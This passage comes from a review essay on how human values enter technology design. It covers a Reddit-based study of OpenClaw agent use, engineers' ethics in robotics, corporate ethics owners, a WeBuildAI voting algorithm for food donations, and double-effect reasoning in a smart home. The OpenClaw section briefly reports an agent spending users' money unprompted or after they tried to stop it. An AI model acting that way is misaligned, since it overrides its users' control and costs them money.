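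The designers had reason to suspect that management would decide what efficiency meant. Cha and colleagues cite Joan Greenbaum's research on computing workplaces, which found that managers often raised measurable output by tightening control, and that this tended to increase resistance. Programmers, for example, resisted by using free software without permission instead of the expensive software management had bought.

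Workshop participants reasoned about hypothetical situations, such as an order from above to adopt AI or a client with strict compliance rules, so the researchers did not observe comparable behaviour directly. Three of the five groups each came from a single organisation. This helps because their members shared real colleagues and constraints, but it may also have made them careful about what they said. A fieldworker in a design team could find out whether someone who defends rigour in a workshop still reads all twelve interviews at the end of the week.

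### Handing the work to an agent

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. A user can ask it to fix a program, and it may edit the files, run the tests and save the result under her name before she checks on it.

The largest study of such use is by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between the end of January and late April 2026. Almost all were comments, which the study also counts as posts. A language model then reduced the collection in stages:

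1. It looked for first-person accounts of using OpenClaw or trying to use it, and kept 187,479 posts.
2. It picked one excerpt from each post and gave it one main value, one part or setting of the agent, and a verdict on whether the value was met. After the researchers removed posts with missing or unusable labels, 73,093 remained.
3. Where the excerpt reported a consequence for the user, the model labelled that too. This applied to 44,767 posts.

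The researchers took 12 of their 21 values from value sensitive design and added nine, including affordability and meaningful human control. They left out courtesy, reasoning that politeness between people has little to do with delegation, and sorted the 21 values into six groups.

| Value group | What is at stake | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind | 77.3% |
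| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and computing resources it consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it works reliably and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use it at all | 42.8% |

People were most satisfied with what the agent let them do and least satisfied with getting it to run. One user was about to give it a phone number and a debit card, and one gave up after three attempts to install it.

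The consequences varied more widely in how often the value was met. It was met in 76.1 percent of posts about time and 67.7 percent of those about task effectiveness (whether the agent did the job and how well), but in only 34.7 percent of those about the burden on money and resources, 29.4 percent of those about supervision, and 10.7 percent of those about exposure to risk.

The last figure does not mean that the agent harmed nine in ten users, because most posts in the risk category were bound to have a value marked "not met". A post entered that category only if it reported or clearly anticipated harm, and the model marked a value as "not met" even when it was only under threat. The exceptions could include posts by people whose precautions had worked.

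The same problem affects the contrast between benefits and drawbacks. "Task effectiveness" covers both success and failure, but "resource burden" and "supervision workload" describe only drawbacks. Ma and colleagues emphasize that supervision came out badly in all six value groups, and they treat it as a burden inherent in delegation. They may be right, but a category defined as the effort of watching and checking would probably come out badly in any study.

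### Why the study looks at settings rather than answers

Ma and colleagues argue that values in agent use attach mainly to the conditions a user sets around a run, their word for one stretch of delegated work. They base this on which topics were unusually common in each value group, although the underlying language model was the most common topic overall, at 26.4 percent of posts.

The study measures how distinctive a topic is to a group of posts by dividing the topic's share of that group by its share of all posts. What the agent consumed and charged for was the topic of 54.4 percent of posts on affordable operation but only 13.0 percent of all posts, a ratio of 4.2. In posts on bounded reach, the distinctive topic was what the agent could access, with a ratio of 5.7. The distinctive topics in posts on reviewability were the record of what the agent did (8.6) and the points where a person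 must approve or step in (9.2). The model itself had a ratio of only 1.5 in posts on dependable operation and 1.2 in posts on autonomous operation.

Some of this follows from the definitions. The high ratio for affordability is unsurprising because posts about it will nearly always concern cost. Dependable and autonomous operation also account for about half of all posts, and people in both groups talked about the model more than anything else. The figures support the claim that cost, access and oversight raise distinct values that someone judging only the model's answers would miss, but they don't show that the answers matter less.

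Topics could also explain why some groups did worse than others, so the researchers compared each group with what its topics would predict:

difference = observed met rate − Σ (share of the group's posts on a topic × met rate for that topic in all posts)

Affordable operation did 3.5 points better than predicted. Its posts were mostly about costs, the topic on which users' values were least often met. Reviewability did 6.5 points worse than predicted, although it had the second-highest overall rate. Autonomous operation did 17 points better than predicted, so its lead did not come from easier topics.

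The argument is clearer from the quoted posts than from the ratios. One user found that the agent woke up 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled, using a paid model each time. Another had set an alert for heavy use and still could not keep consumption down. The complaints are about the agent spending money when nobody had asked it for anything, or after the user had tried to stop it, rather than about bad answers.

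Access worked differently because users could settle most of it before a run. One user put OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not reach personal files. Another warned that the default configuration left the agent's control panel open to anyone who found the computer's internet address. In such posts, users usually worried about what the agent could reach, and few reported actual damage.

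For oversight, Ma and colleagues separate three arrangements:

- A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human".
- A record lets her check afterwards what the agent did.
- A request interrupts a run and waits for her answer.

Users were content with gates and records but complained about the agent's requests, especially when it asked about something they had already approved. One user had set up the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval boxes never appeared.

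The study's term for the whole pattern is value-sensitive delegation, meaning the relationship between a value and the condition that protects it, together with the moment when the user can still change that condition. The moment matters because a spending alert protects very little if it arrives after the money is gone. A user who resets a condition for the next run also treats control as a hypothesis, much as the nurse did with autonomy.

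Analytical work often tests alignment by scoring a model's moral judgements about written scenarios. An agent could score perfectly on such a test and still read a folder its user had meant to keep private. Fieldwork on medical alerts and risk scores similarly found that much depended on the telephone calls and preset decisions around the model.

But the conditions are the user's own, and they may be bad for other people. One user had the agent write to websites to offer guest articles, and was pleased with the outcome. The study does not include the people who received those messages, who are indirect stakeholders in value sensitive design. An agent could score high on the user's autonomy and still annoy these people a great deal.

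### How far to trust 73,093 posts

People who post about OpenClaw are not a representative sample of its users. They were early adopters, many of them technically skilled, and people whose agents handle routine tasks like filing invoices without trouble have little reason to post. The researchers could not tell how many posts came from the same person, so the percentages describe posts, not users. Some posts may also be advertising, although the model was instructed to screen out promotions. Two of the 24 excerpts illustrating the study's themes recommend "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)" in the same unusual wording.

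The labels are another source of error. Six people checked the model's work on 400 posts, and its labels for the main value matched their decisions 94 percent of the time. But they saw the model's label before deciding, and a box left blank counted as agreement. The high agreement between coders has the same weakness, because two people who both leave a label unchanged automatically count as agreeing.

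The researchers had also used these 400 posts to develop the definitions, so the check is weak evidence of how the model performed on the rest. The model was much less reliable for rare values. It scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare values the same weight as common ones, perhaps partly because the calculation treated differently worded corrections as separate labels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge all this and advise caution about the rare categories. A better check would have people code a new random sample without seeing the model's labels.

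Mislabelling of this kind probably doesn't overturn the broadest results, because it would have to be severe and lopsided to produce the gap between 77.3 and 42.8 percent. But it could easily distort a finding about informed consent or freedom from bias, for which the 400 posts contained no agreed examples.

Nobody watched anyone use OpenClaw, and a larger sample would not fix that. A user who writes that nothing is sent without human approval may approve forty messages without reading them. Like the night nurse who no longer notices notifications, she has stopped negotiating, though her settings and posts would suggest careful oversight.

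### Do collections of posts and chats count as fieldwork?

Chat logs are closer to fieldwork than Reddit posts are, because they record the use itself. A Reddit post is a later account of use, written for strangers who may reward a good story, which makes it more like an interview in which the participant chose the question.

However, Reddit is also where users work out what to do with the agent. When one person asks how to stop OpenClaw from repeating its requests and another explains which setting to change, they may be deciding what adequate control requires. A researcher could do ethnography there by reading whole threads, following the same people for months and taking part. Ma and colleagues separated each post from its author and looked for one excerpt in it, which removed most of the exchange. They later read 240 excerpts closely, and most of the study's evidence about users' reasons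 comes from that reading.

The collection is best understood as a very large set of unsolicited complaints and praise. It can suggest what to study, and it includes problems that a designer might not have put in a questionnaire, such as the agent that cost money while idle. It cannot show how common these problems are among users or what people did about them.

Ma and colleagues propose interviews or diaries that follow the same user from one run of the agent to the next. With the user's permission, a researcher could also save the agent's settings each week. If a user removes the approval step for e-mail in March and restores it in April, the researcher can ask what happened in between. The saved settings would show that the user made the change, and the user's answer would help show whether a value was involved.

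### Is the model a party to the negotiation?

So far, the machine has not counted as a party to value negotiation. That was easy to accept for a photocopier or a risk score, but it is harder to accept for a chatbot, which can offer reasons, give way, refuse, and persuade a user to drop a stated concern such as national security. Arzberger and colleagues describe alignment as something users and models construct together.

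People may also respond to a model as they would to someone with opinions. In an online experiment reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI assistant. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the text that people took from the AI by an average of 20 percent. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with regard to the values on the chart, so telling people that it had values was apparently enough to make them write more themselves.

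This shows how people treat a model, but it does not settle whether the model is a party to the negotiation. People who negotiate can normally be held to what they agree. If the nurse agrees to leave a resident alone until his visitor has gone and then doesn't, he can complain, and she can explain herself or apologise. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it may have no record of the agreement in the next session, and it loses nothing by breaking it. Yun and colleagues similarly say that the AI risks nothing in the exchange. Giving a model lasting memory would meet part of this objection. None of these studies was designed to answer the philosophical question of whether a model could have something of its own to lose.

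A chatbot that adapts to its user looks more like a party to the negotiation, but its agreement becomes less informative. When a daughter comes round to the nurse's view about her father's tablets, she has weighed it against her own. A chatbot that adopts a user's view may only be doing what its developers trained it to do, and might agree with her neighbour's opposite view an hour later. Its agreement may therefore repeat the user's judgement without giving her any further reason to trust it.

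People mostly negotiate about an agent like OpenClaw rather than with it. The user decides how much it may spend and what it may access, sometimes after arguing with her family or employer. She or the developers also decide in advance that it will stop to ask permission, even though the request makes it look like a party to the negotiation.

The company behind a chatbot or companion is a better candidate for the other party in the negotiation than the software itself. The company decides how readily the model gives way, and users can hold it responsible, though they seldom get to speak to it. Suppose a woman spends months getting her companion to stop making remarks about her weight, and the remarks return after an update. She can try again with the companion, but her complaint is with the company that released the update.

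## From field findings to design inside organisations

Many people inside a company influence how readily its chatbot gives way to a user, and each may think the decision is someone else's. Fieldwork on patients, families or pedestrians changes a machine only if those inside the company act on its findings. Some ethnographers have therefore studied engineers and their managers, and others have tried to turn what people value into rules that a program can follow.

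### "Nobody here is working on ethics"

For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months among engineers on a Danish project developing an industrial robotic cell, a factory workstation built around a robot. She followed it through conference rooms, workshops, factory floors and lunch rooms, interviewed the people involved, and had them map the cell's parts.

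When she asked about ethics, the engineer in charge of robot development at his institute mimed ticking a box for "not relevant" and told her, "Nobody here is working on ethics." Others thought ethics meant physical safety or whether robots destroy jobs. They said it belonged, if anywhere, at the start of a project, when someone decided whether to build the robot.

Engineering has many formal codes of ethics. The US National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Sorenson objects that this describes an attitude without telling engineers what to do. She also thinks the codes focus on the lone engineer who defies a superior, partly because of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle exploded after managers launched it over engineers' objections.

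The Danish engineers made most of their decisions differently, through small discussions throughout the project. For example, they repeatedly discussed and changed the lights that inform operators about the cell. They talked only about how the cell functioned, never about how it might affect the operators. Codes of ethics don't mention indicator lights, but a light that shows the whole factory floor which operator has stalled could embarrass that person every day.

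But the engineers did follow some rules. One said of safety problems, "we have to change it. And we do." Safety regulations are specific, and a machine needs a CE marking, which declares that it meets European requirements. This suggests the professional codes had little effect because they were vague and nobody checked compliance, rather than because engineers ignore rules. Sorenson prefers to move away from rules altogether, but her evidence doesn't show that this is necessary.

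She then went back to the engineers with true stories about robots and the people who had to work with them, and the engineers began to tell their own. One remembered a shipyard where workers sabotaged a robot that welded pipes into T-joints, because they earned more for that difficult weld than for simpler ones. Another had helped automate a small data-entry task in a sheet-metal workshop. Three years later the workers were still typing in the numbers by hand, because doing so was part of making a new product work, whereas loading metal into a machine was dull.

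Both engineers could see that asking the workers beforehand might have helped. But none of the engineers accepted responsibility for such effects. The software developers said the system integrators, who install the robot, were responsible. The integrators said the customer was, and one of them also mentioned the government. A robot consultant said that "the man with the money decides".

Sorenson concludes that ethnographers could provoke engineers into considering human values during design. She changed what the engineers talked about in interviews, but reports no change to the robotic cell. The engineers may also have been telling a visitor interested in ethics what she hoped to hear.

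### Values levers and ethics owners

The information scientist Katie Shilton looked for what prompts such conversations in everyday work. She did ethnographic research in a university laboratory that was developing ways to collect data through people's mobile phones, which raises questions about privacy and consent. In a 2013 article, she used the term "values levers" for work practices that open a discussion of values and help a team agree to treat those values as design criteria.

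One lever was testing a system on oneself. A programmer who carries the phone for a week may find that the map shows where she slept on Friday, which makes location data seem much more personal. Another was working with people from other disciplines, because they ask why the team needs the data at all. Technical constraints could also help. If storage is limited, the team has to decide what to delete and can consider privacy at the same time.

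Shilton took part in the laboratory's work and advocated for attention to values, so it is hard to know how well the levers would have worked without her. A university laboratory also has more time to talk than a company working towards a launch date. But she and Daniel Greene later studied app developers' online forums and found that Apple's approval process prompted iPhone developers to discuss privacy. These developers needed Apple's approval, much as the Danish engineers needed a CE marking.

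Some companies make particular employees responsible for ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such employees in Silicon Valley and in 2019 named them "ethics owners". An ethics owner might review new products, write guidelines or persuade a team to delay a launch. The researchers found that ethics owners had to work within beliefs their companies already held: that talented engineers can solve ethical problems themselves, that the solution will be technical, and that a company can do only what the market allows.

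These beliefs favour certain kinds of ethics. A checklist or software that measures bias is easier to get approved than a proposal to abandon a profitable product, because it looks like engineering. One of Sorenson's software engineers described the same limit: "Does it make money? No, it doesn't. Then we can't." An ethics owner also gives everyone else in the company someone to refer problems to, which could make it easier for engineers to think ethics isn't their job.

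Researchers who specialise in fairness face constraints too. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe working on fair AI to find out why so much of this research remains mathematical even though funders, regulators and conferences increasingly ask researchers to consider society.

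They attribute this to the need for research to be "doable". A scientist has to fit together an experiment that works, a laboratory with the staff and data to run it, and a wider world that will fund and publish it. When these don't fit, she tinkers, making small local adjustments to get round the difficulty. For example, a doctoral student whose supervisor has no time for a study with users might change the timetable and send video updates instead of holding meetings.

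The computer scientists engaged with social questions to some extent, but they also had to write proposals, find staff, obtain data and produce papers, and they were unsure what socially oriented research would involve. This account of how values enter a system is less flattering than the one in most ethics guidelines, and probably more accurate. A fairness measure may end up in a program because there was a dataset to test it on. Fahimi and colleagues had noticed that computer science dominated a European project to which most of the interviewees belonged, so they knew the setting well but also began with a view about it.

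### Surveillance that was supposed to be ethical

The obstacles were different in a project that had ethics among its aims from the start. Neyland's *Something and Nothing* draws on three years of ethnographic research with a team developing a video surveillance system for an airport and a railway. The team had promised in its original bid to show operators less footage and store less of it, without developing new algorithms. Software would alert an operator to relevant events, such as abandoned luggage, and the system would then delete nearly everything else.

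Deletion turned out to be hard to define. The computer scientists explained that most methods either leave traces from which someone could recover the data or only remove the usual route to it. They had to negotiate with the project's ethics board, the consultants and the two transport companies over which kind of deletion would protect privacy well enough. The deletion system later had trouble with stray images called orphan frames.

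The project had promised ethical surveillance, but its software could not cope with an ordinary concourse. The worst problems came near the end, when the team had to demonstrate the technology to outside audiences. The system mistook a wall for luggage. It also classified someone's head as a complete person and, because this "person" was so small, calculated that he or she must be far away, inside a forbidden area that the team had set up for the demonstration.

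These failures were ethical as well as technical, because the promise of privacy depended on the software's ability to tell which footage was relevant. A false alarm leads an operator to look at someone who has done nothing, and if the software misses an abandoned bag, it may delete footage that the police need. An ethics board could have approved keeping only relevant footage without noticing how much this depended on the software's ability to recognise a suitcase.

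### Anthropologists among AI researchers

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, has done fieldwork among machine learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NYU's *Spencer Kaplan*, many of them build the most capable generative systems yet often describe these systems as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan is studying how they apply techniques from the human sciences and from managing human workers to these systems. He is also interested in how "responsible AI" projects express human values computationally, according to CASTAC's *Spencer Kaplan*.

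In October 2026, after an Anthropic employee publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, the American radio programme Marketplace interviewed him to help outsiders understand what it compared to an unfamiliar civilisation. His dissertation is still in progress, so it is too early to weigh its findings. But these researchers already seem very different from the Danish engineers, who had hardly thought about consequences beyond safety and jobs. Fieldwork could find out whether people who worry about the future of humanity also give much thought to the office worker who has to check an AI agent's output.

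Money may also discourage people from objecting. The writer Jasmine Sun, who reports on the same community, told 80,000 Hours that the community promotes the belief that people without equity in leading AI companies will have no economic leverage in future. Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to resign. Sun's work is journalism rather than academic ethnography, and her remark does not show how many employees think this way.

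### Letting models of people vote

The engineers in these studies rarely asked the people affected what they wanted, but a project in Pittsburgh invited the people an algorithm would affect to help build it. The algorithm was for 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to handle more than 100 donations and often made the convenient choice, so 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

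In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, described how the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations had designed an algorithm to recommend recipients. The main conflict was between equity, meaning more food for those in greater need, and efficiency, meaning shorter drives. Donors were often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation would favour recipients there. The work took a year and had five stages:

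1. The researchers selected the factors the algorithm would consider. They took those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study and for which there were reliable data. The final eight included travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood served and the number of weeks since the organisation last received a donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
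3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own rule, by giving points to the factors directly. Many then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the software could update its estimates.
4. Fifteen participants compared the two resulting models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the one that the software had learned, and five chose the rule they had written.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by a vote. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

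The learned model is a weighted sum. For participant *i* and a possible recipient with features *x*, it calculates:

score = β_i · x

Here β_i is that participant's list of weights. To use invented weights as an example, a volunteer's model might subtract 1 point for each minute of driving and add 2 for each percentage point of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10 percent poverty would score −10 + 20 = 10. A pantry 30 minutes away in an area with 30 percent poverty would score −30 + 60 = 30, so the model would rank the second pantry higher.

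Building the models made some people reconsider their views. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. The director of a shelter kept the rule he had written, even though it matched only 76 percent of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought that policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers. His rule was less accurate by the usual measure, which is a fair test only if his answers reflect his values better than his rule does.

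The method also influenced the values it was supposed to record. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations, and one volunteer said writing rules felt "robotic".

### How the vote works

The program uses the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, each voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice gets 1 and a third gets none.

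All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. The table uses these weights, but the options and rankings are invented. For simplicity, everyone within a group agrees. The shelter is nearby, the club is far away and has the greatest need, and the pantry is in between.

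| Group | Votes | Ranking | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Club, pantry, shelter | 0 | 46 | 92 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry, club, shelter | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, pantry, club | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter, pantry, club | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 | 124 | 116 |

The pantry wins although only 24 of the 100 votes put it first, because nobody put it last. If each group had 25 votes, the pantry would still win, but the shelter would beat the club by 100 points to 75. The Borda rule therefore tends to favour compromises, and the weights determine whose second-best outcome comes next.

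### What changed, and for whom

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on the charity's past donations. It distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

A test on past data cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the drives or whether a pantry would have had room in its fridge. The comparison with dispatchers also does not show that voting caused the improvement. The dispatchers were overworked and often chose for convenience, so a single expert who gave more weight to need might have done as well. But the expert could not have supplied the agreement of the people who depend on the service, which is a benefit in itself if it comes from the right people.

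The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally know nothing about how the food arrives, and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and their average household income was $65,700. Participants gave the charity's three employees about 15 votes each, although the employees' own decisions had produced the unequal distribution of food. They had a good reason, since the employees knew most about the whole operation, but it left the charity, the governing organisation, with nearly half the power.

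The vote closely resembles a proposal to let survey answers decide what driverless cars should do in a crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which makes that proposal, mentions that some of its researchers were also working on the food service. The objection that a popular answer may still be wrong applies to both. But the Pittsburgh voters were a few dozen people who knew the service and would live with the results, and they were dividing up food and driving time, where people often want only a fair compromise.

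*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that when different groups contribute parts of an AI system, each group's model could vote using the same method. The paper's own systems did not use such a vote, because the researchers assembled and ran them centrally.

### A fire and a light switch

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that designers cannot make a machine's decisions correct just by asking stakeholders to rank their values and sign off the result, which is a simpler method than voting. Their main example is a mistake they made while developing their own software for ethical reasoning.

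The software controlled an imaginary smart home by the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Such an action is permissible only if the good outweighs the bad, some good is intended, nothing bad is intended, and nothing bad is the means by which the good comes about. In the example there is a fire at night, and the developers expected the home to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave:

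1. The home turns on the lights.
2. The lights are on, which counts as −1 because they use electricity.
3. People can see.
4. They leave the house.
5. They are safe, which counts as +10.

The total is 9, so the good far outweighs the bad. But people need the lights on to get out, so something with a negative value is the means to something good. The software therefore ruled out the evacuation. This obstacle would not have arisen in daylight, because nobody would have needed the lights.

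Every entry in the model seems reasonable, and most residents would have approved a list that put their lives far above their electricity bill. The failure came from how the entries worked together. Somebody had given electricity use a value of −1 to stop the home from wasting power, but under the principle, this made it an evil that no good could justify. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting electricity use as a separate side effect of having the lights on, rather than as a step towards safety.

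No stakeholder had approved this model, and a single laboratory mistake is weak evidence of how often sign-off would fail. But it shows that people can approve the right values and still get the wrong behaviour. Stakeholders might have caught the error if they had seen the decision instead of the list, since anyone would object to a house that does nothing in a fire. Lee and colleagues had taken a step in this direction by showing participants where their two models disagreed.

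Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of check. One establishes whether the program correctly applies its ethical theory. The other tests whether the theory and values are the right ones, using scenarios in which people have already decided what should happen. In an earlier project, they considered an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its options might include an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field full of people. Software examined every combination of options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field.

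Fieldwork could supply such scenarios. The care home study would provide at least two. When Mr H. is eating and his medication can wait, the robot should stay quiet. When the resident has Parkinson's disease, it should interrupt the meal. An engineer can test both scenarios on every new version of the software. These tests would catch a robot that treats all meals alike, but they would not reveal a situation that the fieldworker never saw.

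### Context, disagreement and time

Some of what people know is lost when researchers turn it into factors and weights. Stakeholders in Pittsburgh had said that how quickly an organisation could hand out food mattered, but this was not one of the algorithm's eight factors. The algorithm also estimated need partly from a neighbourhood's poverty rate. One participant worked at a food pantry that had 500 clients a month in an area where the rate was only 5 percent. These clients were probably poorer than most of their neighbours, so the rate would understate their need in a way that a dispatcher who had visited the pantry would recognise.

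The researchers sometimes left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the clients' race, sex or age and lead participants to answer with prejudice. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that nobody could say a women's shelter needed something different from an after-school club.

The dispatcher can still see where groups disagree, because her screen shows how each one ranked an organisation. She can see that volunteers placed it near the bottom, but not why. They may dislike the distance, or they may have learned that nobody is there to open the door after five. In a meeting, someone could have told her, and the group might have changed the delivery time instead of choosing another pantry. The models cannot propose an option that is not on the list. Only five participants attended the workshop where stakeholders discussed one another's models, so most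 of the negotiation took place within individuals.

A model also preserves a person's views from one point in time. Thirteen participants gave the software new answers after writing their own rules, which suggests that their views were still developing. Eight others dropped out of the later sessions when their schedules or jobs changed. If the charity never updates the models, the model of someone who has left could go on voting for years, and opinions formed before a local factory closed would decide who gets food afterwards. Dennis and Fisher imagine systems that learn users' values as they change, recheck themselves against standard scenarios, and give a warning when a user's preferences seem contrary to ordinary ethics. That would keep the model current, but somebody would still have to choose the scenarios.

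### Dourish's objection

Some ethnographers think that people who search their studies for design rules misunderstand the work. In 2006 Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the expectation that every ethnographic paper on technology should end with a list of "implications for design". He argued that reviewers often judged the whole study by this list, treating ethnography as a way to collect facts about users and overlooking analysis that might have changed how designers understood the problem.

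He also objected to the division of labour in which ethnographers report what people do and designers decide what to do about it. This treats any mismatch between a technology and people's lives as a defect to fix in the next version. But people always adapt technology to their own purposes, and designers can't do all of that for them in advance. At Duke, for example, a list of implications for Sepsis Watch could have included a better screen for the nurses, but not the tact they used when phoning senior doctors.

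The best response to a field finding may also be to build nothing, as Eric Baumer and Six Silberman argued in 2011. The shipyard robot is a small example. The engineer who told Sorenson about the sabotage thought the company should have changed how it paid the welders, a remedy that a list of design features for the robot would not have included.

An engineer can reply that a machine needs a specification. Dennis and Fisher define verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements, so without requirements there is nothing to check. The buttons marked "taken" and "refused" were also a specification, though a bad one. If the ethnographer refuses to provide requirements, the machine will still do something when Mr H. is eating. A programmer who has never been to the care home will decide what it does, perhaps without noticing that they are making a decision.

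This reply is strong when the organisation is going to build the machine anyway, but it does not answer Dourish's complaint about treating the list as the whole value of a study. An ethnographer can give the engineer ten scenarios and still write about why the care home has two staff for thirty residents. But if the engineer asks only for scenarios, the fieldworker will probably look only for things the robot could do differently.

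Designers can also specify who decides instead of what the decision should be. "Offer 'later' and let the care worker choose" is precise enough to program and test, and it lets her use what she knows about the resident. WeBuildAI similarly gives the dispatcher twelve recommendations rather than one.

Leaving room for judgement has a drawback, as it did in Allegheny County, where racial gaps narrowed most in the cases where supervisors had least discretion. A tired dispatcher with 100 donations to place may pick the nearest of the twelve organisations. If most dispatchers do that, much of the gain in equity could disappear, and the test on past donations would not have shown this. The charity would have to compare dispatchers' choices with the recommendations and ask them about the differences before deciding to shorten the list.
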